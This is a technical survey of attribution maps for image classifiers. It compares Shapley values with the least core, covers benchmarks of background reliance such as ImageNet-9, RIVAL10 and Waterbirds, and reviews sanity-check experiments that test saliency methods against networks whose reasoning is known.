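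Their theory assumes that a distractor becomes less helpful, on average, as more of the image becomes visible. If rⱼ is the average of Δ(T) over all contexts with j visible patches, and m is the number of patches outside D, the assumption is

r₀ ≥ r₁ ≥ … ≥ rₘ.

For the fire, r₀ = 2 and r₁ = −1. The assumption concerns only averages, so individual contexts can break the pattern.

The Shapley value of D, treated as a single feature, is the plain average of r₀ to rₘ, so it can be positive even if D lowers the score in the complete image. Nagarajan and colleagues compare the Shapley value with the least core, another idea from game theory.

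### The least core

Like Shapley values, the least core divides the whole score among the features, but without averaging. It compares what each group of features receives with what the group would score if only its members were visible. A group that would score more than it receives has a shortfall. Ideally no group would have one, but this is often impossible. For the stove, the frame would need at least 4 points and the fire at least 2, but there are only 3 to divide.

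The *least core* is the set of divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. If x(A) is the total value given to the features in A, N is the whole image, and scores are relative to the baseline, we look for the smallest ε that allows

x(N) = v(N) and x(A) ≥ v(A) − ε for every group A.

For the stove, the frame must get at least 4 − ε and the fire at least 2 − ε. Since the two values add up to 3, the smallest possible ε is 1.5, which gives the frame 2.5 and the fire 0.5. These are also the Shapley values, so we need a larger example to see a difference.

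*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with six features. Four useful features contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14 points, and two distractors contribute 5 points each. A 60-point bonus applies if all four useful features are visible and both distractors are hidden. All six features together score 50, but the four useful features alone score 100.

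If we add the features in random order, a given distractor removes the bonus only if it comes fifth, after all the useful features and before the other distractor. This happens in 1 of every 30 orders and lowers the score by 55 points. In the other 29, the distractor adds 5 points. The average change is (29 × 5 − 55)/30 = 3, so each distractor gets a positive Shapley value.

The least core gives each group of features at least its own score minus ε, with ε as small as possible. The useful features score 100 by themselves, so they must get at least 100 − ε. The two distractors score 10 together, so they must get at least 10 − ε. With only 50 points to divide, the smallest possible ε is 30, so the useful features get 70 in total and the distractors get −20.

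The least core does not determine how to divide the −20 or the 70. The table shows the Shapley values and three divisions from the least core.

| Feature | Shapley | Least core, solver's first answer | Least core, smallest sum of squares | Least core, nucleolus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful (6) | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful (8) | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful (12) | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
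| Useful (14) | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

The nucleolus minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on. The two distractors are interchangeable, but the solver's first answer gives one of them +5 and the other −25. The division with the smallest sum of squares gives the distractors equal values, but it also gives all four useful features the same value, even though one contributes more than twice as much as another.

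### How large the gap must be

Nagarajan and colleagues derive a minimum for the gap between the Shapley value of a distractor and its value in the least core. Let C be everything in the image except D. The least core must give C at least v(C) − ε, so what remains for D is at most

v(N) − v(C) + ε = rₘ + ε.

Since the Shapley value is the average of r₀ to rₘ,

gap ≥ (average of r₀ to rₘ) − rₘ − ε.

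The gap must therefore be large if the distractor helps in most contexts but does a lot of harm in the complete image, unless ε is also large. For the stove, the minimum gap is 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 0, which is consistent with the equal values. In the six-feature example, treating the two distractors as one feature gives an average effect of (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 50)/5 = −2. The minimum gap is then −2 + 50 − 30 = 18, which equals the difference between −2 and −20.

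The two distractors together have a Shapley value of −2, but their separate values total 6. If we add the distractors one at a time, the second does no harm because the bonus is already gone. The theorem applies to a region treated as a single feature, whereas the main experiments divide each region into patches and add up or average the patches' values.

### The red-marker experiment

To test the theory, Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. They put a red marker on every dog image, 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images. The marker was therefore evidence for "dog" and a potential distractor for "cat".

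They divided each image into 64 patches and measured how the marker changed the cat logit in 2,000 random contexts. For each network, they kept 100 correctly classified cat images in which the marker raised the logit on average in the lowest-scoring 20% of contexts and lowered it in the highest-scoring 20%. In these images, the marker's average effect for ResNet-50 was +0.35 in the lowest-scoring contexts and −0.37 in the highest-scoring ones. For ViT-B/16, the averages were +0.92 and −1.33.

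The next table shows the average value of a marker patch in images where the marker covered at least 40% of one or more patches. The Banzhaf value is similar to the Shapley value, but it averages over contexts in which each other patch has a 50% chance of being visible.

| Network | Shapley | Banzhaf | Least core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.419 | 0.355 | −0.221 |

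For ViT-B/16, the least core gives the marker a negative value, while both averages give it a positive one. The result for ResNet-50 is weaker. Nagarajan and colleagues computed the least core from 6,400 random groups in which each patch had a 50% chance of being visible, as in the Banzhaf value, which makes that value the fairer comparison. Using it shrinks the ResNet-50 gap from 0.179 to 0.035, so much of the original gap may come from sampling different contexts.

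They also found that raising the proportion of visible patches from 20% to 80% reduced the marker's average effect by 0.60 for ResNet-50 and by about 1.8 for ViT-B/16. The same happens with the stove formula. If the frame is visible with probability p, the fire's average effect is 2 − 3p, which falls from 1.4 when p is 20% to −0.4 when p is 80%. Any such average depends on how much weight we choose to give each context.

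### Fires and flags in photographs

Nagarajan and colleagues then looked for distractors in Salient ImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs in which people have marked features that networks respond to. They considered only features that most annotators judged to be outside the main object. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and filled the hidden ones with the average ImageNet colour. The table gives two examples, with logits from a partly hidden photograph that has strong evidence for the class, before and after adding the region.

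| Target class | Region | Logit without region | Logit with region | Shapley | Least core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stove | Fire | 9.00 | 7.80 | 3.60 | 0.85 |
| Flagpole | US flag | 9.87 | 7.05 | 3.76 | 1.77 |

The fire and the flag each raised the logit in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. The least core gave them less credit than Shapley values did, and gave relatively more to the stove's structure and the pole. But its values for the fire and the flag are still positive, so a reader of either map would take them as evidence for the class.

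The full results show the same pattern. The control regions are randomly placed regions that affected the score but did not reverse sign.

| Network | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Cases with higher Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 354 distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Controls | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 108 distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
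| ViT-B/16 | Controls | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

A higher Shapley value is clearly more common among the distractors. However, Nagarajan and colleagues kept a natural region only if its average effect was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, with the expected sign in at least 60% of the sampled contexts of each kind. They also left regions that reversed sign out of the controls. The study therefore does not show how common such regions are in photographs.

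The way they ranked contexts may also have produced some of the reversals. They called a context strong if its score without the region was high, then subtracted that same score to get the region's effect. If a partly hidden photograph happens to score unusually high, adding almost any region is likely to bring the score back down. A contextual distractor is a region that lowers the score in the complete photograph, but their selection rule didn't require this. Checking it takes only one more run of the network, with the whole region covered. This is also a more direct test than either map of whether the fire is lowering the "stove" score in a particular photograph.

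### The cost of computing the least core

An exact calculation needs the score of every possible group of regions, and 49 patches form too many groups to score. Even with 16 features, which form 65,534 groups to consider, half of Kera and colleagues' attempts to compute the nucleolus hit a 60-minute limit. The rest took 36 minutes on average. They propose an approximation called the entropic least core, which gives a single answer close to the nucleolus. It took about 5 seconds on the same problems but still used the scores of all the groups.

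For photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues had to use a random sample of groups of patches, so their theorem does not guarantee the gaps they measured. The theorem's minimum gap depends on the constraint for the whole image without the distractor. When each of 49 patches has a 50% chance of being visible, nearly all the sampled groups contain between 14 and 35 patches, so the sample almost certainly lacks this constraint. The measured gaps are still real differences between two sets of computed values.

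Sampling also makes distractors harder to find. In simulated problems with 10 or 14 features, Kera and colleagues used the least-core division with the smallest sum of squares, as Nagarajan and colleagues did for photographs. It gave negative values to all the distractors when they used every group, and to 88% when they used a random 10% of the groups. Shapley values estimated from the same sample were negative for 47% of the distractors.

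## Measuring how much a prediction rests on the background

There are two common ways to measure how much a classifier relies on context. One is to add up the attribution inside and outside the object's outline and compare the totals. The other is to keep the object, change the background and see how the prediction changes. Adding up attributions takes little computation, but the result is only as reliable as the map. Changing the background tests the classifier directly, but flaws in the edited images can also affect the prediction.

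### The outside-to-inside ratio

Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object and a box around each object. Their measure is

μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box / average relevance per pixel inside the box.

A ratio of 0 means that the background gets no relevance overall, and a ratio of 1 means that a background pixel gets as much relevance as an object pixel, on average.

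One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes many small patches of the image, averages the descriptions and applies a linear classifier. The other was a deep network. The table gives the ratios for some classes.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
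| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 0.43 | 0.30 |

For "boat", the Fisher vector classifier put most of the relevance on the water below the boat. Its average precision on the test set for this class was still close to the network's (71% against 77%), so the score alone gave little sign of the difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to do much worse on boats out of the water, but they did not test this.

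Their figures contradict their other conclusion, that deep networks ignore context. The network had the higher ratio in 8 of the 20 classes, and its ratios for chairs and sofas were well above its average. Both usually appear in furnished rooms, which may help the network recognise them.

Because μ compares averages per pixel, the background can hold a large share of the total relevance even when μ is low. Suppose the box covers 20% of the picture and μ is 0.28, the network's ratio for boats. The background then gets 0.28 × 80 = 22.4 units of relevance for every 20 units in the box, or 53% of the total. If the box covered half the picture, the same ratio would put only 22% of the total outside it.

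The ratio also depends on how people draw the boxes. A box around a climbing aeroplane contains a lot of sky, which counts as part of the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues found higher ratios on ImageNet and attributed them to boxes that cover less of the object. The signs of the relevance values matter too. In one sheep photograph, the Fisher vector classifier gave the grass positive relevance and a human face negative relevance. Adding these values partly cancels them, even though both regions affected the score.

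### Swapping backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a set of test images called ImageNet-9 to measure the effect of backgrounds directly. It groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Software cuts out each object and pastes it onto a different background:

- Mixed-Same uses a background from another image of the same class.
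- Mixed-Rand uses a background from a random class.
- Mixed-Next always uses the next class in a fixed order, so the background is consistently wrong.
- Only-FG uses plain black.

Cutting and pasting objects leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which can cause errors on their own. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare Mixed-Rand with Mixed-Same rather than with the original photographs. Both sets contain pasted objects, but only Mixed-Same has backgrounds that fit the object's class. They call the difference in accuracy between the two sets the *background gap*.

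A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 6.0 points. The gap was 14.3 points for a ResNet-50 trained only on images from the nine classes. The reason for the difference is unclear. Using more training images from the nine classes did not noticeably shrink the gap, and using narrower classes shrank it only slightly.

An average gap can hide much worse cases. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. Some backgrounds from insect photographs made the network classify up to 52% of other objects as insects.

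They also estimate that a standard network needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. This figure counts every case where the network classified the original image correctly but got it wrong with a random background. The estimate has no Mixed-Same control, so some of the 35% probably reflects damage from cutting and pasting.

### Attribution maps on swapped backgrounds

Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, combined the two approaches by computing attribution maps for ImageNet-9 images with swapped backgrounds. They used 3,602 images in which context filled more than 30% of the picture. If A is the map and M is a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, their *volume attribution* for context is

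V_C = Σ A × (1 − M) / Σ A.

The object's share is the same formula with M in place of 1 − M, so the two shares add up to 1.

They tested five networks and made maps with Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, ScoreCAM, guided backpropagation and FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent. The last column is the background gap, calculated from their figures.

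| Network | Original | Black | Same class | Random class | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes only | 95.8 | 84.5 | 90.7 | 76.2 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 96.9 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 86.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet | 95.4 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| ViT (base) | 96.5 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 5.6 |

With random backgrounds, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 12.1 points, from 95.9% to 83.8%. It fell by 6.3 points even when the backgrounds were of the right class, so only about half of the drop is due to the background's class. Accuracy fell less, by an average of 2.5 points, when Adhikari and colleagues kept the original background and added fog, snow, blur, noise or pixelation to it.

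The version of ResNet-50 trained on nine classes relied more on the background than the standard version by both measures. Its context share with ScoreCAM was above 60%, compared with below 40% for the standard version, and its background gap in the swaps was also larger.

In other respects, the maps barely changed with the background. Among images that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the context share was nearly the same for every kind of background. It stayed above 30% even when the background was plain black, noise or an average colour. Adhikari and colleagues conclude that attribution methods assign importance to context regardless of what it contains, and that this makes them unreliable.

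The maps may well be unreliable, but there are other possible explanations for these results.

First, most of the methods discard negative values. Suppose an object covers 50 cells of a map, each with a value of +1, and the background covers 100 cells, half with +0.5 and half with −0.5. The background's values add up to zero, but if we set the negative ones to zero, the background accounts for 25 of the new total of 75, or 33%. Small fluctuations over a large background could therefore produce a context share above 30% even if the background's net contribution is zero. However, the formula needs non-negative values to give a meaningful share. With +3 on the object and −2 on the context, V_C would be −2/1, or −200%.

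Second, each map explains the class the network predicted. If a photo shows a sofa beside a lake and the network predicts "lakeside", a correct map should highlight the lake. This may be why the context share was about 20% higher for misclassified ImageNet-9 images than for correctly classified ones. To measure how the lake affects the score for "sofa", we would have to keep "sofa" as the target class.

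Looking only at correct predictions excludes images in which a new background changed the prediction to a wrong class, so the images that remain are those in which the object was decisive. The background may still have lowered the score for the right class in these images, but maps without negative values can't show this.

Third, a blank background can still affect the score. A black background lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.9% to 88.1%, although some of that loss may come from cutting out the object. A black background also carries information, because its edge traces the object's outline. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and tested it on pictures with the object removed, it scored about 23%, compared with 11% for guessing. They suspect that the network used the size of the removed area.

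A context share near zero would not prove that a method is reliable either. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a value of zero, so it would pass the black-background test whatever the network did.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid is another likely source of context attribution. For ResNet-50, each cell normally covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a bright cell at the edge of an object extends onto the background. This would happen with any background, which is consistent with the shares staying stable.

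Adhikari and colleagues also found similar context shares for large and small objects, and inferred that object size has little effect on reliance on context. The ratio μ used by Lapuschkin and colleagues would lead to a different conclusion. If the context share is 35%, μ is 0.36 for an object that fills 40% of the picture and 0.10 for one that fills 15%. By total attribution, the two predictions rely equally on context, but by average attribution per pixel, the prediction for the small object relies on context much less. Comparing reliance on context across object sizes therefore requires choosing one of these definitions first.

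### Adding noise to the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or the background, instead of cutting and pasting, and compared how much accuracy fell in each case. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of each object. They tested seven noise levels, with ten random trials for each image at each level.

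If a_fg is the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two, the *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)).

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. For example, a model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 70% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative RFS means that background noise lowers accuracy more than object noise does.

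All the networks had at least 90% accuracy on clean images, but their RFS differed widely. It was lowest for ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a network. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked such attacks to reliance on backgrounds. RFS increased with the noise level for vision transformers but was mostly stable for ResNets. It was often negative for ships and birds.

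They then compared these results with Grad-CAM maps, measuring how well the brightest part of each map overlapped the object. The average overlap was similar across networks despite large differences in RFS, so someone choosing a network by its maps would have missed most of what the noise test showed. The maps were more useful for comparing classes, and highlighted water for ships and twigs for birds.

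The two tests measure different things, so their disagreement does not prove that the maps were wrong. The overlap score counts only values above half the map's maximum, so it misses a weak but widespread effect of the background. Noise can lower accuracy by adding a distracting texture, even if the network did not use the original background. The noise test shows which region is more sensitive to noise, but not why. A larger region also receives more noise in total, although Moayeri and colleagues got similar results after correcting for this.

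### Recent vision and vision-language models

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 models by pasting objects onto 1,137 backgrounds. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones, depending on the model. Plain black, white or noise backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, which is further evidence that a blank background is not neutral. When the object was removed, six representative models still predicted its class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3% of the time on average.

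Accuracy fell on average as the background became less related to the object. Natural scenes mostly made unrelated objects harder to classify, but in some scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose instead. The result also depends on how we measure relatedness. The study used similarities between classes inside trained classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve.

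ViT-B/16 sometimes misclassified an image even though many individual patches indicated the right object. The right class was among the top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases. A map can therefore highlight the object even when the prediction is wrong, since the network may detect the object but still base its prediction on the background.

Many recent models, such as CLIP, learn from pictures paired with text. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with short descriptions of the classes. A common test for such models is Waterbirds, a dataset of images in which waterbirds and landbirds are pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Researchers report the accuracy for the worst of the four combinations, because the average can be high even when a model often misclassifies waterbirds on land.

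In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy was 31.5% in the worst group and 60.0% overall. They told Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow written instructions, to ignore the background, but its accuracy was still lower in the worst group (70.6%) than overall (86.5%).

Zaazou and Thomas (2026) report in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that accuracy in the worst group was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same type. Guessing would give 50%. The two studies' figures for CLIP differ by almost 20 points, perhaps because the studies used different versions or descriptions, so a single figure is weak evidence about CLIP in general.

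Zaazou and Thomas also suggest how the background affects a prediction. These models turn each image into a vector, and the vector for a whole scene was close to the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The cosine similarity between the scene vector and that sum, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. If the vectors add in this way, the background would shift the score in much the same direction whatever the object is.

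Chat models that accept images have similar trouble with objects that don't fit the scene. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four models whether certain objects were present in photographs. For objects that fitted the scene, GPT-5 scored 100 on a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms. It scored 61 on the same photographs when asked about unexpected objects, or expected ones that were absent. It missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

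Li and colleagues changed the object in the question, so the new objects may also have been smaller or harder to see. That could explain part of the drop, which they attribute purely to the mismatch with the scene. In their larger benchmark, the unexpected objects always came from the half of objects that took up less of the picture. GPT-5 scored 79 on that benchmark. Newer models have since replaced it, but *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) still found that multimodal models did poorly at classifying objects that defy the usual associations.

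### When context is good evidence

Using the background can be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too, and may need to when an object is blurry or distorted. For example, rails are a sensible clue to a distant train. Roder and Schweighofer treat a background as spurious if its link with the class isn't causal. This is strict for everyday use, because it would make rails spurious too, since they don't make something a train. As with the snow behind the wolves, the most important practical question is whether the clue still works where people will use the classifier.

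Suppose the visible part of an animal makes "cow" twice as likely as "camel", and sand is ten times as common behind camels as behind cows. If the two animals are otherwise equally common and the clues are independent, "camel" is the better answer, by 10 to 2. On a farm where both animals stand on sand equally often, the sand doesn't help distinguish them, so "cow" is the better answer, by 2 to 1. Sand is legitimate evidence in the first case but a shortcut on the farm, even though the classifier, the photograph and the attribution map could be identical in both.

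The strength of the evidence from the object also matters. If the animal is clearly visible and the odds in favour of "cow" are 1,000 to 1, sand should not change the answer, even where sand is a reliable clue. A network that still predicts "camel" gives the background too much weight. Background swaps can reveal this if the pasted object is still easy to recognise.

Training a network to ignore backgrounds can help when the background is an unreliable guide to the class. Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds images in which every bird had its typical background. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% when they automatically swapped the backgrounds during training. But ignoring backgrounds can reduce accuracy when they are a reliable guide. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, its accuracy rose by 17.3 points on images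 with random backgrounds but fell on the original photographs, where the background was a useful clue.

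## Testing maps against models whose reasoning is known

Nobody knows what the correct attribution map looks like for an ordinary trained network. People's expectations can't serve as the standard, because one of the main uses of the maps is to find reasons that nobody expected. Satisfying formal axioms doesn't show that a map is correct either. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a map with the same value at every pixel satisfies several proposed axioms, including conservation.

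Researchers therefore test attribution methods on networks about which they know something for certain. In the weakest tests, they know only that the network has learned nothing. In stronger tests, they know that part of the image cannot affect the output, or they have forced the network to use a particular feature.

### Random weights and random labels

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when we destroy that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages, working from the output back towards the input. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original.

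In a second test, they shuffled the labels of two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
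| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Map changes but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also stayed the same with random weights.

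The object stays visible in gradient times input because the input is one of the two factors. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0 is the background. Random gradients of 2, −1, −0.5 and 1.5 give a map of 0, 0, −0.45 and 1.2. Another set, −1, 3, 0.7 and −2, gives 0, 0, 0.63 and −1.6. Both maps show the same shape, with opposite signs. Adebayo and colleagues found that, for integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but only when the maps kept their signs. Displaying absolute values would hide the change.

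Slopes can also trace outlines in an untrained network, as Adebayo and colleagues show for a network with one convolutional layer. A simpler version uses a row of six pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 7, 7 and 7. Each unit computes ReLU(right pixel − left pixel − 1) for two neighbouring pixels, and the score is the sum of the units. Only the unit at the edge is active, with an output of 4, so the slopes are −1 and +1 for the two pixels beside the edge and 0 for the rest. This map marks the edge whatever the picture shows. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

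### When a random network highlights the right object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these results may depend on the choice of images. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps would then be similar even if the attribution method were perfect. Most ImageNet photographs also have a single object near the centre.

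They therefore designed tasks in which training should change the relevant part of the picture. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The classes were split into two groups, with espresso in the first and baboon in the second. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to ignore the baboon. After training, a ResNet-18 classified 77% of the pairs correctly. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network. Guided backpropagation also passed similar tests with altered digits.

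These experiments rely mainly on example maps. They show that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but they do not make its maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map is not evidence of what the trained network has learned, even if it happens to be correct. The espresso result is also compatible with the nearly identical "cat" and "dog" maps described earlier, because the network in that example had learned to recognise both animals, whereas the one in the espresso experiment had learned to ignore one of the two photographs.

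Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test may be too weak for choosing between methods. A method that returned random noise, with new noise for each set of weights, would pass it. Yet researchers sometimes treat a pass as proof that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, infers this because its maps changed greatly when a transformer's weights were random. The test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

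*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical version of the test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once. The paper recommends treating a random network as the null hypothesis and checking how strong a result the same analysis would produce when there is nothing to find.

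For example, suppose a trained network's maps place 58% of their total attribution on the object. That would be striking if maps from random networks of the same design placed 20% there, but not if 20 random networks gave figures between 50% and 60%. The paper also suggests comparisons with partly trained networks, or with networks in which only one block is random, which can show which part of the training a result depends on.

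A random comparison does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the same behaviour equally well. The paper treats this as the deeper problem, and cites as evidence work in which researchers altered images to change the attribution map arbitrarily without changing the output.

### Cells that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used networks in which some attributions are certainly wrong. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The score for a map is

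positive attribution in the correct cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

A map with the same value everywhere scores 0.25. In an ordinary grid, a score below 1 doesn't prove that the map is wrong. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, fur in one cell may really raise the classifier's score for the breed in the other.

To remove this doubt, they processed each cell separately and gave it its own output. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells. A map for the top left output should leave the bottom right cell blank, because that cell has no connection to the top left output.

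Gradient times input and integrated gradients were nearly perfect on the disconnected grids, because the slope of a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. They did little better than chance on the ordinary grids. Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grids, but on the disconnected ones it marked both copies of the repeated class because it averages slopes. This averaging also produced false highlights in the masked VGG-16 described earlier.

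Occlusion also did well on the disconnected grids, because covering a disconnected cell does not change the score. RISE, another removal method, did not do well. It hides parts of the image with many random masks, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produces. A useless pixel gets credit whenever a mask leaves it visible together with a useful one, and 1,000 masks were not enough to cancel this out.

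Rao and colleagues then compared the methods at the same layer. Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short final part of the network, while gradient times input usually covers the whole network. When they applied gradient times input and integrated gradients to the last layer as well, both located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM located the cell very poorly when applied to early layers. Much of its apparent advantage therefore comes from the layer at which it is normally applied.

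Blurring the maps also helped on VGG-11. When Rao and colleagues blurred integrated gradients at the pixels with a window 257 pixels wide, more than half the width of the grid, the method did better than Grad-CAM. The two methods also agreed much more about which grids were easy, with their rank correlation rising from 0.34 to 0.80. But blurring gradient times input did not help on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside a network and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they tested a VGG-11 that included this step, most of the benefit disappeared there too.

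In a follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same patterns in deeper convolutional networks. They also added LRP, which did better than every other method on the ordinary grids at every depth. The version they used combines different rules and passes relevance only through positive contributions in the convolutional layers. The score counts only positive values, which favours this version. The results also varied greatly with a setting called γ, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions get, so a good score for one version of LRP is weak evidence about another.

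The grids can show that an attribution is impossible, but not whether the values inside the correct cell are right. Researchers can check those values only if they know which feature the network uses.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Adding a feature that predicts the label does not guarantee that a network will use it. One earlier benchmark gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and expected a correct map to highlight the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* found that a network trained on those images could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone or both. A map that highlighted the animal might therefore have been correct even though the benchmark counted it as wrong.

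The same paper solves the problem by making the original image useless. It starts with photographs of two bird species and keeps each label with probability r, otherwise switching it to the other species. A network that uses only the original photograph can then expect an accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r).

When r = 0.5, each image gets one of the two new labels at random, with equal probability. The next step is to alter all the images that have one of these labels, but not those with the other, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A network that labels well over half the test images correctly must be using the alteration.

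Of 100 networks trained in this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. A correct map for these networks should place almost all its attribution in the altered region. None of the five methods tested did so consistently. The best, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, placed an average of 69% of the attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there, so SHAP was about halfway between a random map and a correct one.

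The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which fits the earlier discussion of encoded absences. A removal method such as LIME can hide a watermark, but it can't easily create one where there is none. Making an alteration more visible consistently improved the result only for SHAP with watermarks. This is awkward, because people need the most help with artefacts that they can barely see. The paper recommends a dry run before using any method: train a network that must use a known feature, then check that the method finds it. (The next section covers a 2026 experiment with watermarks.)

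### Rules that need context

A network may also use a feature only when something else is present. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) simulated this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Their images are 64 pixels wide and show up to three white objects on black: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They trained networks on seven rules and checked that each network followed its rule on every combination of objects. Two of the rules depend on a single object. The other five depend on several, for example:

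- If the small box is present, answer 1 if the large box is also present, and 0 if it is not.
- If the small box is absent, answer 1 for B and 0 for A.

Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half its attribution fell on the relevant objects. For the two simple rules, most methods met this standard on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation did not. Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule succeeded on every combination of objects for both simple rules. Even for the simple rules, adding an irrelevant object to the picture drew attribution away from the relevant one.

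Every method did worse on the five complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached the standard on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one version of LRP succeeded on all combinations for a complex rule, and it did so for just one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so a reader could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

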